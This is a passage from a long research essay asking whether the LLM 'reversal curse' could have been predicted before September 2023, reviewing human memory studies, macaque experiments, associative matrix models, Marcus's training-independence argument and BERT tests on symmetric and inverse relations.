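# Was the reversal curse predictable? The evidence available before September 2023

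## What the reversal curse is and what a forecaster would have had to predict

A large language model shows the reversal curse when training on sentences of the form "A is B" teaches it to produce B when prompted with A, but not to produce A when prompted with B. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named the failure and gave this example. After training on "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany", a model may correctly answer a question about who Scholz was but not "Who was the ninth Chancellor of Germany?"

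People disagreed immediately about whether the result was surprising. In the comments on *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, the post that announced the paper, one of the paper's authors said that they had asked a number of AI researchers about it before publication and that many were surprised. One reader thought the result was obvious from the title, while another would have confidently predicted the opposite for the largest models. The findings differ in strength, and someone could have predicted the weakest without predicting the rest, so judging between these views requires looking at the findings in some detail.

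### How a model takes in a fact

An autoregressive language model, such as GPT-3, produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token on the basis of the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these stepwise probabilities:

p(x₁, …, x_L) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_L₋₁)

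At each position in a training text, training compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make that token more probable. One example from the paper, about an invented person, is "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the model predicts the film's title, the name is already in the text, so the adjustment makes the title more probable given the name. When it predicts the name, the title has not yet appeared, so training on this sentence never directly makes the name more probable given the title. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), a forward example reinforces predicting B from a context that contains A, but the reverse question requires a prediction that the example never directly reinforced.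 Masked language models such as BERT, which learn to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides, are trained on both predictions, so applying results about them to GPT-3 requires a separate argument.

Even without a direct push, training on "A is B" could still raise the probability of "B is A" indirectly. Berglund and colleagues point out that people vary the order of their sentences, so a body of text that contains "A is B" is more likely than chance to contain "B is A" as well. A model that had learned this regularity would raise the probability of the second sentence after training on the first. They also sketch why this might not happen. An update on "A is B" may alter the model's representation of A so that it carries information about B, but the update does not depend on whether the model will later have to predict A from B. Anyone could have made both arguments before the paper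 appeared, but neither settles the question without an experiment.

Pretraining is the first and by far the longest phase of training, on a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller set of texts. A fact learned in either phase is stored in the weights, and the model no longer has access to the sentence that stated it when answering a question. A fact given in context, however, is in the prompt, so the model can use its exact wording while answering.

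Facts stored in a model's weights can be hard to retrieve. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, give the example of a model that learns a country's capital from a plain statement. The model may complete that statement correctly but fail when a colon replaces "is", even though the order is the same. In a thread of 24 September 2023, copied into the LessWrong discussion of the reversal curse paper, Neel Nanda, who studies the internal mechanisms of neural networks, described a stored fact as a one-way look-up table, in which the model has to learn the entry from B to A separately from the entry from A to B. He found the reversal curse unsurprising for this reason, though he posted the thread three days after the paper came out.

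### Invented celebrities

To test reversal cleanly, an experimenter has to know that the model never saw the fact in the other order. Real facts offer no such assurance, so the first experiment in *The Reversal Curse* used made-up ones. GPT-4 generated names and descriptions, each description meant to fit exactly one person, and the team divided the pairs at random into three subsets of 30 facts. The first subset always gave the name before the description, and the second always gave the description before the name. Facts in the third appeared in both orders, in separate documents; they served only as extra training material and never as test questions. Every fact came in 30 paraphrases, which kept the order of the original, or 30 for each order in the third subset. That made 3,600 training examples in all. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 models on this set and then tested them with prompts that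 the training data did not contain. For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, the share of exactly matching answers was:

| Order in training | Asked in the trained direction | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 96.7% result serves as a control, since it shows that the model could produce an invented name in reply to a description when the training text had put the description first. The 50.0% is lower partly because a long description is harder to match word for word than a name.

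A score of zero does not by itself prove that the model learned nothing in reverse, since a weak association could exist without being strong enough to change the answer. A later replication in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) shows how this can happen. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same data and had it score four candidate names for each description. Random guessing would have been right about 25% of the time, but the model's accuracy was near zero because it always gave higher scores to names that had appeared at the end of a training sentence, whatever the description.

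The second measurement in the 2023 paper is therefore more informative. It compares how probable the correct name is, given a description in the prompt, with how probable a random name from the fine-tuning set is. Berglund and colleagues made this comparison for four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with three training runs for each size. None of the twelve runs showed a statistically significant difference. In eleven of them, the random name was slightly more probable on average than the correct one, including the run with the lowest t-test p-value, 0.07.

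Each run is weak evidence on its own. With 30 names per run, the reported p-values imply that the correct name would usually have had to be at least about three times as probable as a random one for the test to detect the difference. The twelve runs are also not independent, because they share the same 30 facts. Still, even a modest gain that the test missed should have made most of the gaps favor the correct name, and the gaps did not mostly favor it.

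In English, "A is B" does not always imply "B is A". "The apple is red" does not reverse, for example, and a commenter on the announcement post argued that a model might be right not to infer the reverse. This objection has some force against the paper's claim of a failure of logical deduction, but less against the experiment, because each description was meant to pick out one person. An author replied that even if it was uncertain whether the sentence reverses, the model should have given that person's name a somewhat higher probability. The likelihood test found no such increase.

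### Real parents and reversed instructions

The second experiment used real people. The team asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It named the parent 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 child-parent pairs. When given the parent and asked for the child, it answered correctly for 33% of those pairs. In the best-known example, GPT-4 named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Cruise as Pfeiffer's son.

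The 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction, and it counts a pair as a success if at least one of ten attempts was correct. Averaged over the attempts, the figure is 28%. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid giving out information about private individuals, which would lower accuracy more in one direction than the other. Berglund and colleagues addressed this by testing the Llama-1 models, which had no such further training and were also much better at naming the parent. In the discussion of the post, an author conceded that the Tom Cruise example was a poor choice, since other sources refer to the mother by different names. The main limitation is that nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained, so the experiment shows an asymmetry in a deployed model but cannot show whether the 33% came from transfer or from texts that happened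 to put the parent first. Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this experiment tentative.

A third experiment trained Llama-1 models on instructions instead of facts. The instructions took either the form "Answer [question] with [answer]" or the reverse, "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". Each set had 1,100 instructions. For 1,000 of them, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, which gave the models many examples of how to follow the instructions. The models were tested on the other 100. Accuracy was above 80%, with a best score of 88%, when the instructions put the question first, but at most 7% when they put the answer first. "The Reversal Curse" estimates that a model giving plausible answers at random could reach about 5%.

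### What the authors tried, and the one thing that worked

Much of the work in "The Reversal Curse" was a search for a setting where reversal would succeed. The team tried twenty combinations of learning rate and batch size (how many examples the model processes before each adjustment) on the smallest GPT-3, and also tested the larger sizes and Llama-7B. They included 30 paraphrases per fact because their earlier work had found that paraphrases improve generalization from trained statements. The third subset was also meant to help. Half of all the training examples concerned people whose facts appeared in both orders, which gave the model many chances to learn that facts in this collection reverse. In the instruction experiment, the team extended training from 5 passes through the data to 20, and accuracy stayed between 0% and 7%.

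They also tried prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights alone and trains an artificial prefix to its input. Over ten runs with Llama-1 7B, the model did well on rewordings that kept the trained order. When the order was reversed, it predicted a person's name no better from that person's description than from descriptions of other people.

The GPT-3 models did succeed when the invented facts were in the prompt, with accuracy between 96.67% and 100%. Lampinen and colleagues later put the whole dataset in their model's prompt and got close to perfect accuracy on the reversed questions, compared with near zero after fine-tuning. So the failure comes from what training on a sentence leaves in the weights, rather than from an inability to treat "A is B" and "B is A" as the same fact.

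This exception could easily have misled a forecaster. Anyone who used GPT-4 in the summer of 2023 had seen it reverse facts given in the conversation, and could have taken that as evidence that it could also reverse facts learned in training.

### Three different forecasts

The prediction "models will have trouble with reversed facts" could mean several things, and we need to distinguish them to assess fairly what people could have foreseen.

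The mildest claim, the weaker-recall claim, is that a model will recall a fact less well in reverse than in the direction of training. The stronger no-transfer claim is that training in one direction will not measurably improve recall in the other. The boldest, the robustness claim, is that the failure will persist across model sizes, with paraphrases, and with added examples of facts in both orders.

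Each claim builds on the one before, so a consistent forecaster cannot give it a higher probability and might reasonably give it a much lower one. Evidence for an earlier claim does not by itself support a later one. Most people can recite the alphabet backwards without ever having practised, though slowly and with mistakes, so their recall is weaker in reverse but there is plenty of transfer. Similarly, a small network that failed completely at reversal would support the no-transfer claim for that network but provide little evidence about a model a thousand times larger. The reader who expected the largest models to succeed disagreed with the robustness claim, but could consistently have accepted the other two for small models.

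Different experiments bear on each of these claims. The celebrity-parent experiment is evidence only of weaker recall, because the order in which the training text named parent and child is unknown. The main test of no transfer is the likelihood comparison with invented names. The evidence for robustness is that results were similar across model sizes and settings, but this covers only the settings the team tried.

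The robustness claim covers only added examples of *other* facts in both orders. If a model trains on the tested fact itself in both orders, it no longer has to infer the reverse. In the post's discussion, an author defined the curse as the failure to infer B → A when no training document puts B before A, and agreed that training on reversed text would probably remove the symptom. The definition excludes even a passage like "A is B. A is also C", since B comes before the second A. Someone who said in 2022 that a model would need to train on both orders was therefore predicting the curse.

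Results from after September 2023 cannot count in a forecaster's favour, but they help settle which of the three bets would have been right. Recall is still weaker in reverse in much stronger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Among facts that GPT-5 could reproduce in their original setting, it recalled 82.9% when asked in the order of the source text and 74% in reverse. Letting it reason before answering cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, and the paper concludes that the models hold the association in both directions and merely fail to recall it. That does not follow for facts seen in one order only. Wikipedia's facts recur elsewhere, often in the opposite order, and a multiple-choice question includes the missing name, so the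 model can start from that name and use the forward direction.

The no-transfer claim still holds for ordinary fine-tuning on the invented celebrities. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports that it failed completely even with several attempts per question. Models trained to reason before answering had some success, but less than models given the facts in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuning alone produced some reversal above chance when the tested facts belonged to a larger set of related statements about categories and their properties, perhaps because the other statements provided an indirect route to the answer.

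The robustness claim has held up worst, at least when extended beyond what the 2023 paper tested. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data and got a one-billion-parameter model to succeed on 50% of reversals, against almost none with forward facts alone. Even models that succeed may not have learned the two directions as a single fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied models trained to predict in both directions and found signs that these stored the forward and reverse versions as separate entries. Reversal worked only when the models had also been trained to predict the first entity.

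### The cutoff

*The Reversal Curse* appeared on 21 September 2023. A forecaster can get credit only for evidence that was public before that day, which leaves the following:

- **Before 2020:** studies of how well people recall in each direction (those that Berglund and colleagues cite run from 1995 to 2019), and work on early neural networks.
- **2020:** tests of BERT on symmetric relations, which hold both ways under one name, such as "is married to", and on inverse relations, such as "parent of" and "child of".
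- **2022:** an edit to a GPT model's weights that moved the Eiffel Tower to another city, and took hold in one direction only.
- **2023, before the cutoff:** tests of whether edited facts reach their logical consequences.
- **August 2023:** estimates, by a method called influence functions, of how much a training text affects a model's output when its word order matches the prompt and when it does not.

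Berglund et al. had run into the failure during an earlier project, but no one else could have used what they knew privately. A paper by Allen-Zhu and Li with a closely related finding came out a few days too late to count as prior evidence.

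## Human memory and early neural networks: recall in two directions

Long before anyone trained a language model, psychologists were studying whether people can reverse what they learn. In their usual method, paired-associate learning, participants study arbitrary pairs of items, such as "absence – hollow", and later try to recall one word when shown the other. The cue is "absence" in a forward test and "hollow" in a backward test. This is about as close as human experiments come to what Berglund and colleagues tested in GPT-3.

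### One link or two

In the first half of the twentieth century, most psychologists thought of an association as a link from a stimulus to a response. On that view, studying a pair of items, A and B, strengthens a link from A to B and a separate link from B to A, and one can be strong while the other is weak. In 1962 Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz proposed instead that studying a pair joins the two items into a single whole, which either item can bring back. They called this associative symmetry.

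Average scores seemed to support Asch and Ebenholtz. *Associative symmetry and memory theory* (Kahana, 2002) reviewed the experiments. In the 1960s, Bennet Murdock found that people recalled word pairs almost equally well forward and backward, regardless of the delay before the test, the pair's position in the list or how many times they had seen it. When other researchers found a difference, it was usually under 10%, and it often depended on the words rather than their order. For example, nouns were better cues than adjectives whichever came first.

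But two separate links can also produce equal averages. If half of all forward links and half of all backward links work, independently of each other, both tests give 50%, even though success with a pair in one direction doesn't predict success in the other. Kahana therefore tested every pair twice and checked whether people recalled the same pairs both times. Forward and backward success should correlate almost perfectly if each pair is one link, and the correlation should be near zero if it is two independent links.

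Fifteen students studied lists of 12 noun pairs, seeing each pair for two seconds at a time and one, three or five times in all. After a distracting task they took two tests on every pair, half of the pairs in the same direction both times and half in opposite directions. On the first test they recalled 56.9% of the words in the forward direction and 56.5% in the backward direction. To measure how well the first result predicted the second, Kahana used a statistic called Yule's Q:

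Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

Here a is the number of pairs recalled on both tests, b the number recalled only on the first, c the number recalled only on the second, and d the number recalled on neither. Q runs from −1 to +1. It averaged 0.88 when both tests went in the same direction and 0.91 when they went in opposite directions. Recalling a pair from A to B therefore predicted recalling it from B to A about as well as it predicted recalling it from A to B again.

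Aenugu and Huber later objected that differences between people and between word pairs can produce symmetry artificially, since a student with a good memory does well on both tests. Kahana had calculated Q separately for each student, which removes the differences between people, but some pairs are still easier than others. Students can also learn from the first test, because recalling a pair is practice. Both effects raise the correlations, which were so close to 1 that they left little room for a gap between the two conditions. The experiment is good evidence that the links are not fully independent, but weaker evidence that there is only one link.

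Either way, these results would have misled a forecaster who expected a language model to learn "A is B" as students learn a word pair. That forecaster would have predicted that the model would recall the fact equally well in both directions.

### When people do favor one direction

The exceptions are more useful because some resemble how a language model trains. In the anticipation method, a participant repeatedly sees A, tries to produce B, and then sees the correct answer. This is close to next-token prediction, and according to Kahana's review it reliably makes forward recall better than backward recall. Asch and Ebenholtz argued that the link between A and B could still be symmetric, because producing B repeatedly makes it easier to recall in general and so gives it an advantage as an answer.

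In a 1970 experiment by Nancy Waugh, participants who had already learned a list of pairs practiced it 15 more times in the forward direction. They answered faster over the first five or six rounds, but slowed almost to their original speed when Waugh switched the direction. In another experiment from the same year, participants read pairs aloud at one per second, which left little time to rehearse them. Partway through learning, the group tested forward remembered more than the group tested backward. Kahana's students had two seconds per pair and knew they could be tested in either direction, so they could go over a pair in both orders, which an autoregressive model cannot do on its own.

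*Associative asymmetry in probed recall of serial lists* (Kahana and Caplan, 2002) also found that people recall better forward than backward, both in groups of three words and in longer lists. When people can recall a list in any order, they are about twice as likely to follow a word with the one that came after it in the list as with the one that came before it.

*The Reversal Curse* draws its human comparison from backward serial recall, in which people repeat a list in reverse order, a task they find harder than repeating it forwards. Li and Lewandowsky showed in 1995 that changing the visual and spatial features of the study material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggested that the two rely on different processes. This work is a flawed guide to the reversal curse because participants in a typical test have heard the list only moments earlier. The list is therefore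 more like a fact in the prompt, which GPT-3 reversed almost perfectly, than a fact in the weights. Participants can also find the preceding word by silently running through the list forwards. Berglund and colleagues wrote that they knew of no human effect as stark as the models' near-zero scores.

Knowledge built up over years may work differently from pairs learned in a laboratory. The Psychonomic Society's *Why we don't serve "cheese and macaroni"* describes work by Popov and colleagues (2019) on the idea that people hold separate forward and backward links between words already related in meaning, and can strengthen one without the other. A forecaster could have used this to argue for weaker recall in reverse, but it gives much less support to the no-transfer claim, because people could answer in reverse in every human study described here.

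### Monkeys that were not surprised

Other animals come closer than people to failing completely at reversing associations. *Brain mechanisms of reversible symbolic reference* (van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues, 2023) compared people with macaques. The paper was available from March 2023, six months before the cutoff, and Berglund and colleagues cite it.

In the first experiment, 31 people and two macaques learned four pairs, each consisting of a picture and a spoken nonsense word. The picture always came first in two of the pairs and the word in the other two, so the subjects were used to both orders. The team then scanned the subjects' brains while showing them pairs, without requiring any answer. Most pairs were correct and in the learned order, but 10% were wrong pairs in the learned order, 10% were correct pairs in reverse and 10% were wrong pairs in reverse. A stronger brain response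 to wrong pairs than to correct ones indicates that the subject is surprised, and therefore has learned which items belong together.

After 24 exposures to each pair, people showed surprise at wrong pairs in both orders, and no brain region's response differed significantly between them. The monkeys needed about 960 exposures before they showed any surprise, and then only in the learned order. *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, the paper's final version, reports t-values, which measure the size of the effect relative to noise. The strongest response in the monkeys' visual cortex had a t-value of 5.04 in the learned order and −2.24 in reverse, while one human language region had t-values of 5.45 and 6.08.

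Speech sounds may be poor stimuli for monkeys, so the team ran a second experiment with pairs of images, some of which predicted a larger reward. This time, three macaques learned the pairs within 24 exposures, but they again showed no significant surprise at wrong pairs when the order was reversed. People tested on image pairs rated correct reversed pairs as slightly less familiar than correct pairs in the learned order, but far more familiar than wrong ones.

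The study tested so few monkeys that it could have missed a small effect in reverse. The journal's assessment called the macaque evidence incomplete, citing the sample size and possible differences in attention, motivation and experience. Behavioral studies, some much larger, also suggest that reverse recall is weak, but not entirely absent. In one that van Kerkoerle and colleagues describe, 20 baboons learned two pairs of shapes to better than 80% accuracy, then scored 54% when the order changed, against 50% for chance. The baboons later learned reversed pairs slightly better if these matched the original ones, so some trace of the association had carried over.

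A sea lion and a beluga whale also reportedly reversed new associations without specific training. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues suggest that animals may learn to do this after long training on other pairs in both directions. If language models were like these animals, the added examples of both orders in the celebrity experiment should have helped, contrary to the robustness claim.

The animal studies show that a learner can master going from A to B and gain almost no ability to go from B to A. They give no basis for predicting whether a language model would behave like a macaque or like a person.

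### A memory that works in one direction only

Mathematical models of memory make the mechanism easier to see. In one family that Kahana discusses, each item is a vector, or list of numbers, and the memory is a matrix W. Storing the pairs (a₁, b₁), (a₂, b₂) and so on means adding up their products:

W = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + …

To recall the partner of a₁, the model multiplies W by a₁. If all the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, every term except the first is zero, and the result is exactly b₁. Multiplying W by b₁ to recall a₁ gives zero, because b₁ is at right angles to every a. Modelers who wanted backward recall had to add a second set of products, a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ + …, with its own strength.

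Matrix models of this kind go back to the 1970s, so zero reverse recall was a familiar property of simple associative networks decades before GPT-3. Researchers later described the facts stored in a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, in similar terms, as keys that retrieve values. But a matrix like W stores associations in one direction by design, which doesn't explain why a network that learns its weights should end up doing the same.

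### Marcus's argument from training independence

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave such an explanation in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), which argued that the neural networks then popular in psychology could not extend a general rule to new items as people do. One of his examples was a network that Geoffrey Hinton built in 1986 to learn family relationships. It had an input unit for every person and every relation, and an output unit for every person. The network represented Cain by switching on his unit and leaving the other people's units off, a scheme now called one-hot encoding.

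Such networks learn by backpropagation, which adjusts each weight a little after every example. For the weight from unit a to output unit j, the adjustment is

Δw = η · xₐ · (tⱼ − oⱼ) · oⱼ(1 − oⱼ)

where η is the learning rate, xₐ is the activity of unit a, oⱼ is the activity of the output unit, and tⱼ is the target, the activity it should have had. Marcus drew attention to two features of this rule. If unit a is off, xₐ is zero and the weight does not change. And nothing in the formula refers to any other output unit, so teaching one output unit when to respond does not teach another. Marcus called this training independence.

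A small example shows what follows for reversal. Take a network with inputs for Cain, Abel, Noah and "sibling of", outputs for the three people, and no layers in between. All weights start at zero, which puts every output at 0.5, and the learning rate is 1. The network trains once on "the sibling of Cain is Abel". The inputs for Cain and "sibling of" are on, and the target is 1 for Abel and 0 for the other two. The weights from the active inputs to Abel each rise by 1 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, and those to Cain and Noah each fall by 0.125. The weights from Abel's input stay at zero, because that input was off. The outputs are now:

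| Question | Abel | Cain | Noah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the sibling of Cain? (trained) | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Who is the sibling of Abel? (reverse) | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

In the reverse question, the right answer, Cain, scores exactly the same as Noah, who has nothing to do with the fact. Repeating the example does not help, because Cain and Noah receive identical adjustments every time. Berglund and colleagues found this pattern in their likelihood test. Abel scores highest, but only because Abel has been a target before. Lampinen and colleagues saw a similar bias in their model toward names that had come at the end of a training sentence.

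Hinton's network had further layers between input and output, and all the outputs shared the weights in those layers. The argument is therefore less conclusive for this network, and Marcus backed it with simulations. He trained a network to copy strings of ten binary digits, using only strings that ended in 0. When given a string that ended in 1, the network copied the first nine digits but changed the last to 0. Varying the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, and the order of the examples did not change this result. A second type of network learned sentences such as "a rose is a rose" but could not complete "a blicket is a …" when "blicket" was new.

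Marcus also argued that a network trained on "an X is an X" for 999 words would still fail on the thousandth. In another simulation, he taught a network to copy all ten digits, including the last, and then to reverse them using only even numbers. It still failed to reverse odd numbers, so practice with the last digit had not carried over from copying to reversing. This is the best support for the robustness claim in the older literature, because it suggests why examples of *other* facts in both orders might not help.

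### How far the argument reaches

Hinton's network did generalize in some cases. Trained on 100 of 104 family facts, it got three of the remaining four right in one run and all four in another. The people in those four facts had already appeared in the training facts. Marcus's proof concerns inputs or outputs with some feature that never occurred in training. He left open how well networks could do when every feature was familiar.

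GPT-3 falls somewhere between these cases. It has no unit reserved for Daphne Barrington, but builds the name from tokens that were targets in many pretraining sentences. It represents each token as a vector and processes these vectors with weights that all tokens share, so learning about one name can affect predictions about another. The output probabilities must also sum to one, so the outputs are not trained entirely separately, but this constraint does not favor the right name over a wrong one.

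Marcus had considered networks that represent each item with many shared features, and he gave two reasons why this would not solve the problem. New items would often contain an untrained feature, and overlapping outputs would be ambiguous. If Arthur is units 1 and 2, Victoria 3 and 4, Penny 1 and 3, and Mike 2 and 4, then switching on all four units could mean "Arthur and Victoria" or "Penny and Mike". Neither reason applies well to GPT-3. Most invented names consist of familiar tokens, and the model has a separate output for every token, so it can give probability to both "Arthur" and "Victoria" without ambiguity.

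The argument predicts no transfer in a network with one unit per name. It also gives a good reason to expect little transfer in GPT-3, but it doesn't establish how much the shared weights might help.

### What Marcus claimed in September 2023

When the reversal curse paper appeared, Marcus wrote in a blog post that the result was shocking but, in historical context, unsurprising. He said he had discussed this kind of failure in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* and mentioned his "very closely-related result" from 1998 about identity. He also credited the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn with directly anticipating the finding in 1988.

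Marcus's 1998 paper supports him better than the post suggests. Besides the simulations of copying, it contains a passage about reversal. He wrote that someone who learns that Abel is Cain's sibling immediately knows that Cain is Abel's, but that Hinton's network could not infer this. He derived this claim from training independence and did not report testing it. The example also involves a symmetric relation between people new to the network. It is still a clear prediction of a reversal failure, published 25 years before the reversal curse was reported.

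The other two claims are weaker. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a mind able to think that John loves Mary must also be able to think that Mary loves John. But if John loves Mary, it does not follow that Mary loves John. Their argument was also about which thoughts a system can have at all. GPT-3 can easily produce a sentence in either order, but it fails to recall which name belongs in it.

*Relations between Variables*, the chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* that sets out the argument, uses copying as its central example. A system that has learned to copy can work out the answer from the question, even for a word it has never seen. Reversing a stored fact requires retrieving a particular name that the question does not contain, so a network could fail at one task and succeed at the other. The chapter is also more cautious than the post. In it, Marcus rejects the simple claim that multilayer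 networks cannot represent rules and argues that the outcome depends on how a network encodes its inputs.

GPT-3's success with facts in the prompt is a problem for the broader theory. The names were invented, so the model must have applied a general pattern to new items. Marcus had argued that networks without built-in machinery for variables could not learn to do this. He could reply that transformers, unlike the networks of 1998, have a mechanism for copying from earlier text. But then a forecaster could not have applied the 1998 argument to GPT-3 without revising it. The forecaster would also have needed some reason to think that the copying mechanism works on text in the prompt but not on facts in the weights.

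## BERT trained on symmetric and inverse facts, 2020

Marcus had reasoned about networks with one unit per name. *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (Kassner, Krojer and Schütze, 2020) tested reversal in a transformer by training BERT on artificial facts, some of which appeared in only one order. BERT seemed to reverse these facts easily, completing the missing versions correctly 98% of the time for symmetric relations and 87% of the time for inverse relations. Anyone who knew these results in the summer of 2023 had a reasonable basis for predicting that the reversal curse would not occur.

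The numbers are sound, but they are a much weaker basis for predicting GPT-3's behavior than they seem. BERT reversed facts whether or not the reverse followed, and unlike GPT-3, it was trained directly on the reverse prediction.

### An artificial world of triples

Each fact in the experiment was a triple of two entities and a relation, like "Barack, married, Michelle", but with meaningless symbols in place of the words. The team trained BERT from random weights on these facts alone, so they knew exactly which facts it had seen and in which order. Invented celebrities gave Berglund and colleagues similar certainty three years later, although GPT-3 had already been trained on ordinary text.

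A program built the symmetric facts by picking 20 relations, drawing 800 pairs of entities for each, and writing every pair in both orders. The training set included all 16,000 facts in the first order and a random 90% of the reversed ones. The other 10%, about 1,600 facts, formed the test set. The program built the inverse facts the same way, but used a second relation symbol for the reversed fact, as in "Paris, capital of, France" and "France, has capital, Paris". The corpus also contained random facts whose relations followed no rule.

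At test time, BERT received an entity and a relation and had to fill in the missing last entity. Some questions had several right answers, so the score was the share of correct entities among BERT's top m guesses, where m was the number of right answers. It averaged 98.40% for symmetric relations and 87.21% for inverse ones. With 5,000 entities to choose from, random guessing would have scored close to zero. BERT scored only 0.01% on questions that required combining two facts, such as inferring that leopards are faster than snails after learning that leopards are faster than sheep and sheep are faster than snails.

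After training on "Barack, married, Michelle", BERT had to complete "Michelle, married, ___" from its weights, without the original fact in the prompt. GPT-3 later failed in this same setting. Kassner and colleagues stressed that the prompt omitted the fact, because earlier tests of reasoning in BERT had often supplied the premises along with the question. A forecaster therefore could not dismiss the result as another case of a model reversing facts in its prompt. The no-transfer claim was false for this model and these data.

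### Reversing everything

The team then tested relations that followed no rule. For these relations, BERT had seen facts such as "Alice, likes, Bob", with nothing to suggest that the reverse was also true. Given "Bob, likes, ___", it predicted "Alice" in close to 100% of cases, because it had learned to treat every relation as symmetric.

Kassner and colleagues acknowledged that this test was unfair, since nothing in the training data showed that a relation could fail to be symmetric. They therefore added relations whose facts formed chains, such as "Ann, employs, Bob" and "Bob, employs, Carla". The same entity now appeared in both positions but never in a reversed pair, which gave BERT many chances to learn that these relations run one way. BERT memorized the facts it was trained on but treated 85.15% of new ones as symmetric.

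BERT made similar errors with inverse relations. From "Paris, capital of, France", it might correctly derive "France, has capital, Paris", but it also derived "Paris, has capital, France" and "France, capital of, Paris". In a further run, the team added two facts for every inverse pair, each repeating one of the pair's entities and its relation but with a different second entity. Precision on the held-out inverses fell from 87% to 17%.

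That drop may be weaker evidence than it seems that BERT never learned what an inverse is. As the paper describes them, the added facts had no inverses in the training data. They showed BERT that relations have a direction, but they also weakened the evidence that these two relations were inverses. They also gave many questions a second correct answer, which BERT had seen in training and could easily prefer.

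BERT may have learned which entities occur with which relation while largely ignoring their order, which would explain most of these results. Such learning is enough to answer nearly every question about a symmetric relation. For an inverse relation, the model must also learn that two different relation symbols are paired, which may be why it did somewhat worse. Ignoring order would also produce all the false reversals.

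Kassner and colleagues concluded that neural language models easily learn that order does not matter, but struggle to learn that this is true of only some relations. They suggested that people probably lean the other way, because most English verbs describe relations that are not symmetric. A forecaster who applied this lesson to GPT-3 would have expected it to reverse too many facts, but in the celebrity experiment it reversed almost none. The complications in the 2020 paper would therefore not have corrected the impression left by the headline figures, since they too would have led a forecaster to expect reversal.

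The paper limited its claims. The team tested only BERT-base and smaller versions of it, did not systematically vary model or corpus size, and warned that the over-reversal might disappear with millions of examples per relation. But the introduction lists GPT-2 alongside BERT as a pretrained language model, and the title refers to such models in general, so a reader could easily have assumed that the findings applied to both.

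### Models trained on ordinary text

Kassner and colleagues also tested BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, existing models trained on books, Wikipedia and other natural text. RoBERTa-large has the same design as BERT-large but was trained on more data. For each relation, they asked about facts from both sides and counted how often the two answers were consistent, meaning that they obeyed the rule, whether or not they were true.

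| Relation | Consistent | Consistent and correct | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares borders with | 152 | 152 | 2 |
| Is the capital of / has as its capital | 59 | 59 | 1 |
| Is the opposite of | 179 | 170 | 71 |
| Is smaller / larger than (countries) | 54 | 23 | 99 |
| Is smaller / larger than (planets) | 9 | 9 | 36 |

These figures flatter the models slightly, because the team reported whichever of the two was more consistent on each relation.

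The models did well on borders and capitals. They did less well on opposites than the count of correct answers suggests, because they often completed "high is the same as ___" with "low" too. They seem to have learned that the two words go together rather than what "opposite" means.

In the size comparisons, both names were in the prompt and the model chose between "smaller" and "larger", so they did not test whether it could recall an entity. Random choices would have been consistent about half the time. The models were consistent 35% of the time for countries and 20% for planets, so they tended to pick the same word in both orders. One model predicted both that Brazil is smaller than Russia and that Russia is smaller than Brazil.

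### Both orders in the corpus

The near-perfect results for capitals may reflect memorization rather than reversal. Kassner and colleagues found 54,800 Google hits for "Jakarta is the capital of Indonesia" and 1,290 for "Indonesia's capital is Jakarta". If the training text contained both sentences, a model could have memorized each separately. The researchers concluded that nobody could tell inference from memorization in such a case, so they used artificial facts.

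Web hits are a crude measure because they count pages in 2020 rather than sentences in the training data, and cover only two of the many ways to link a city with its country. But they illustrate a problem for every test of facts learned in pretraining. A model may complete a fact correctly in both directions because its training data included sentences in each direction.

The confound also works in the other direction, because one phrasing was more than 40 times as common as the other and rare facts are hard to learn. In another experiment, the team trained a very small BERT on 800,000 artificial facts, more than it could store, and varied how often each one appeared. The model recalled about 80% of the facts it had seen 100 times and almost none of those it had seen fewer than 15 times. The threshold would be different for a larger model, but the pattern suggests that an autoregressive model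 should often recall a real fact better in the order people usually write it. A forecaster could therefore have predicted weaker recall of real facts in the less common order, without any view about whether training in one order helps recall in the other.

A later experiment shows how knowledge from pretraining can be mistaken for transfer. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an autoregressive model, on Wikipedia passages and asked it about the facts in them. It correctly answered about 21% of the questions in the forward direction and 5% in reverse. It had also scored about 5% in reverse when fine-tuning began, so those correct answers probably came from pretraining.

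### Other tests in both directions

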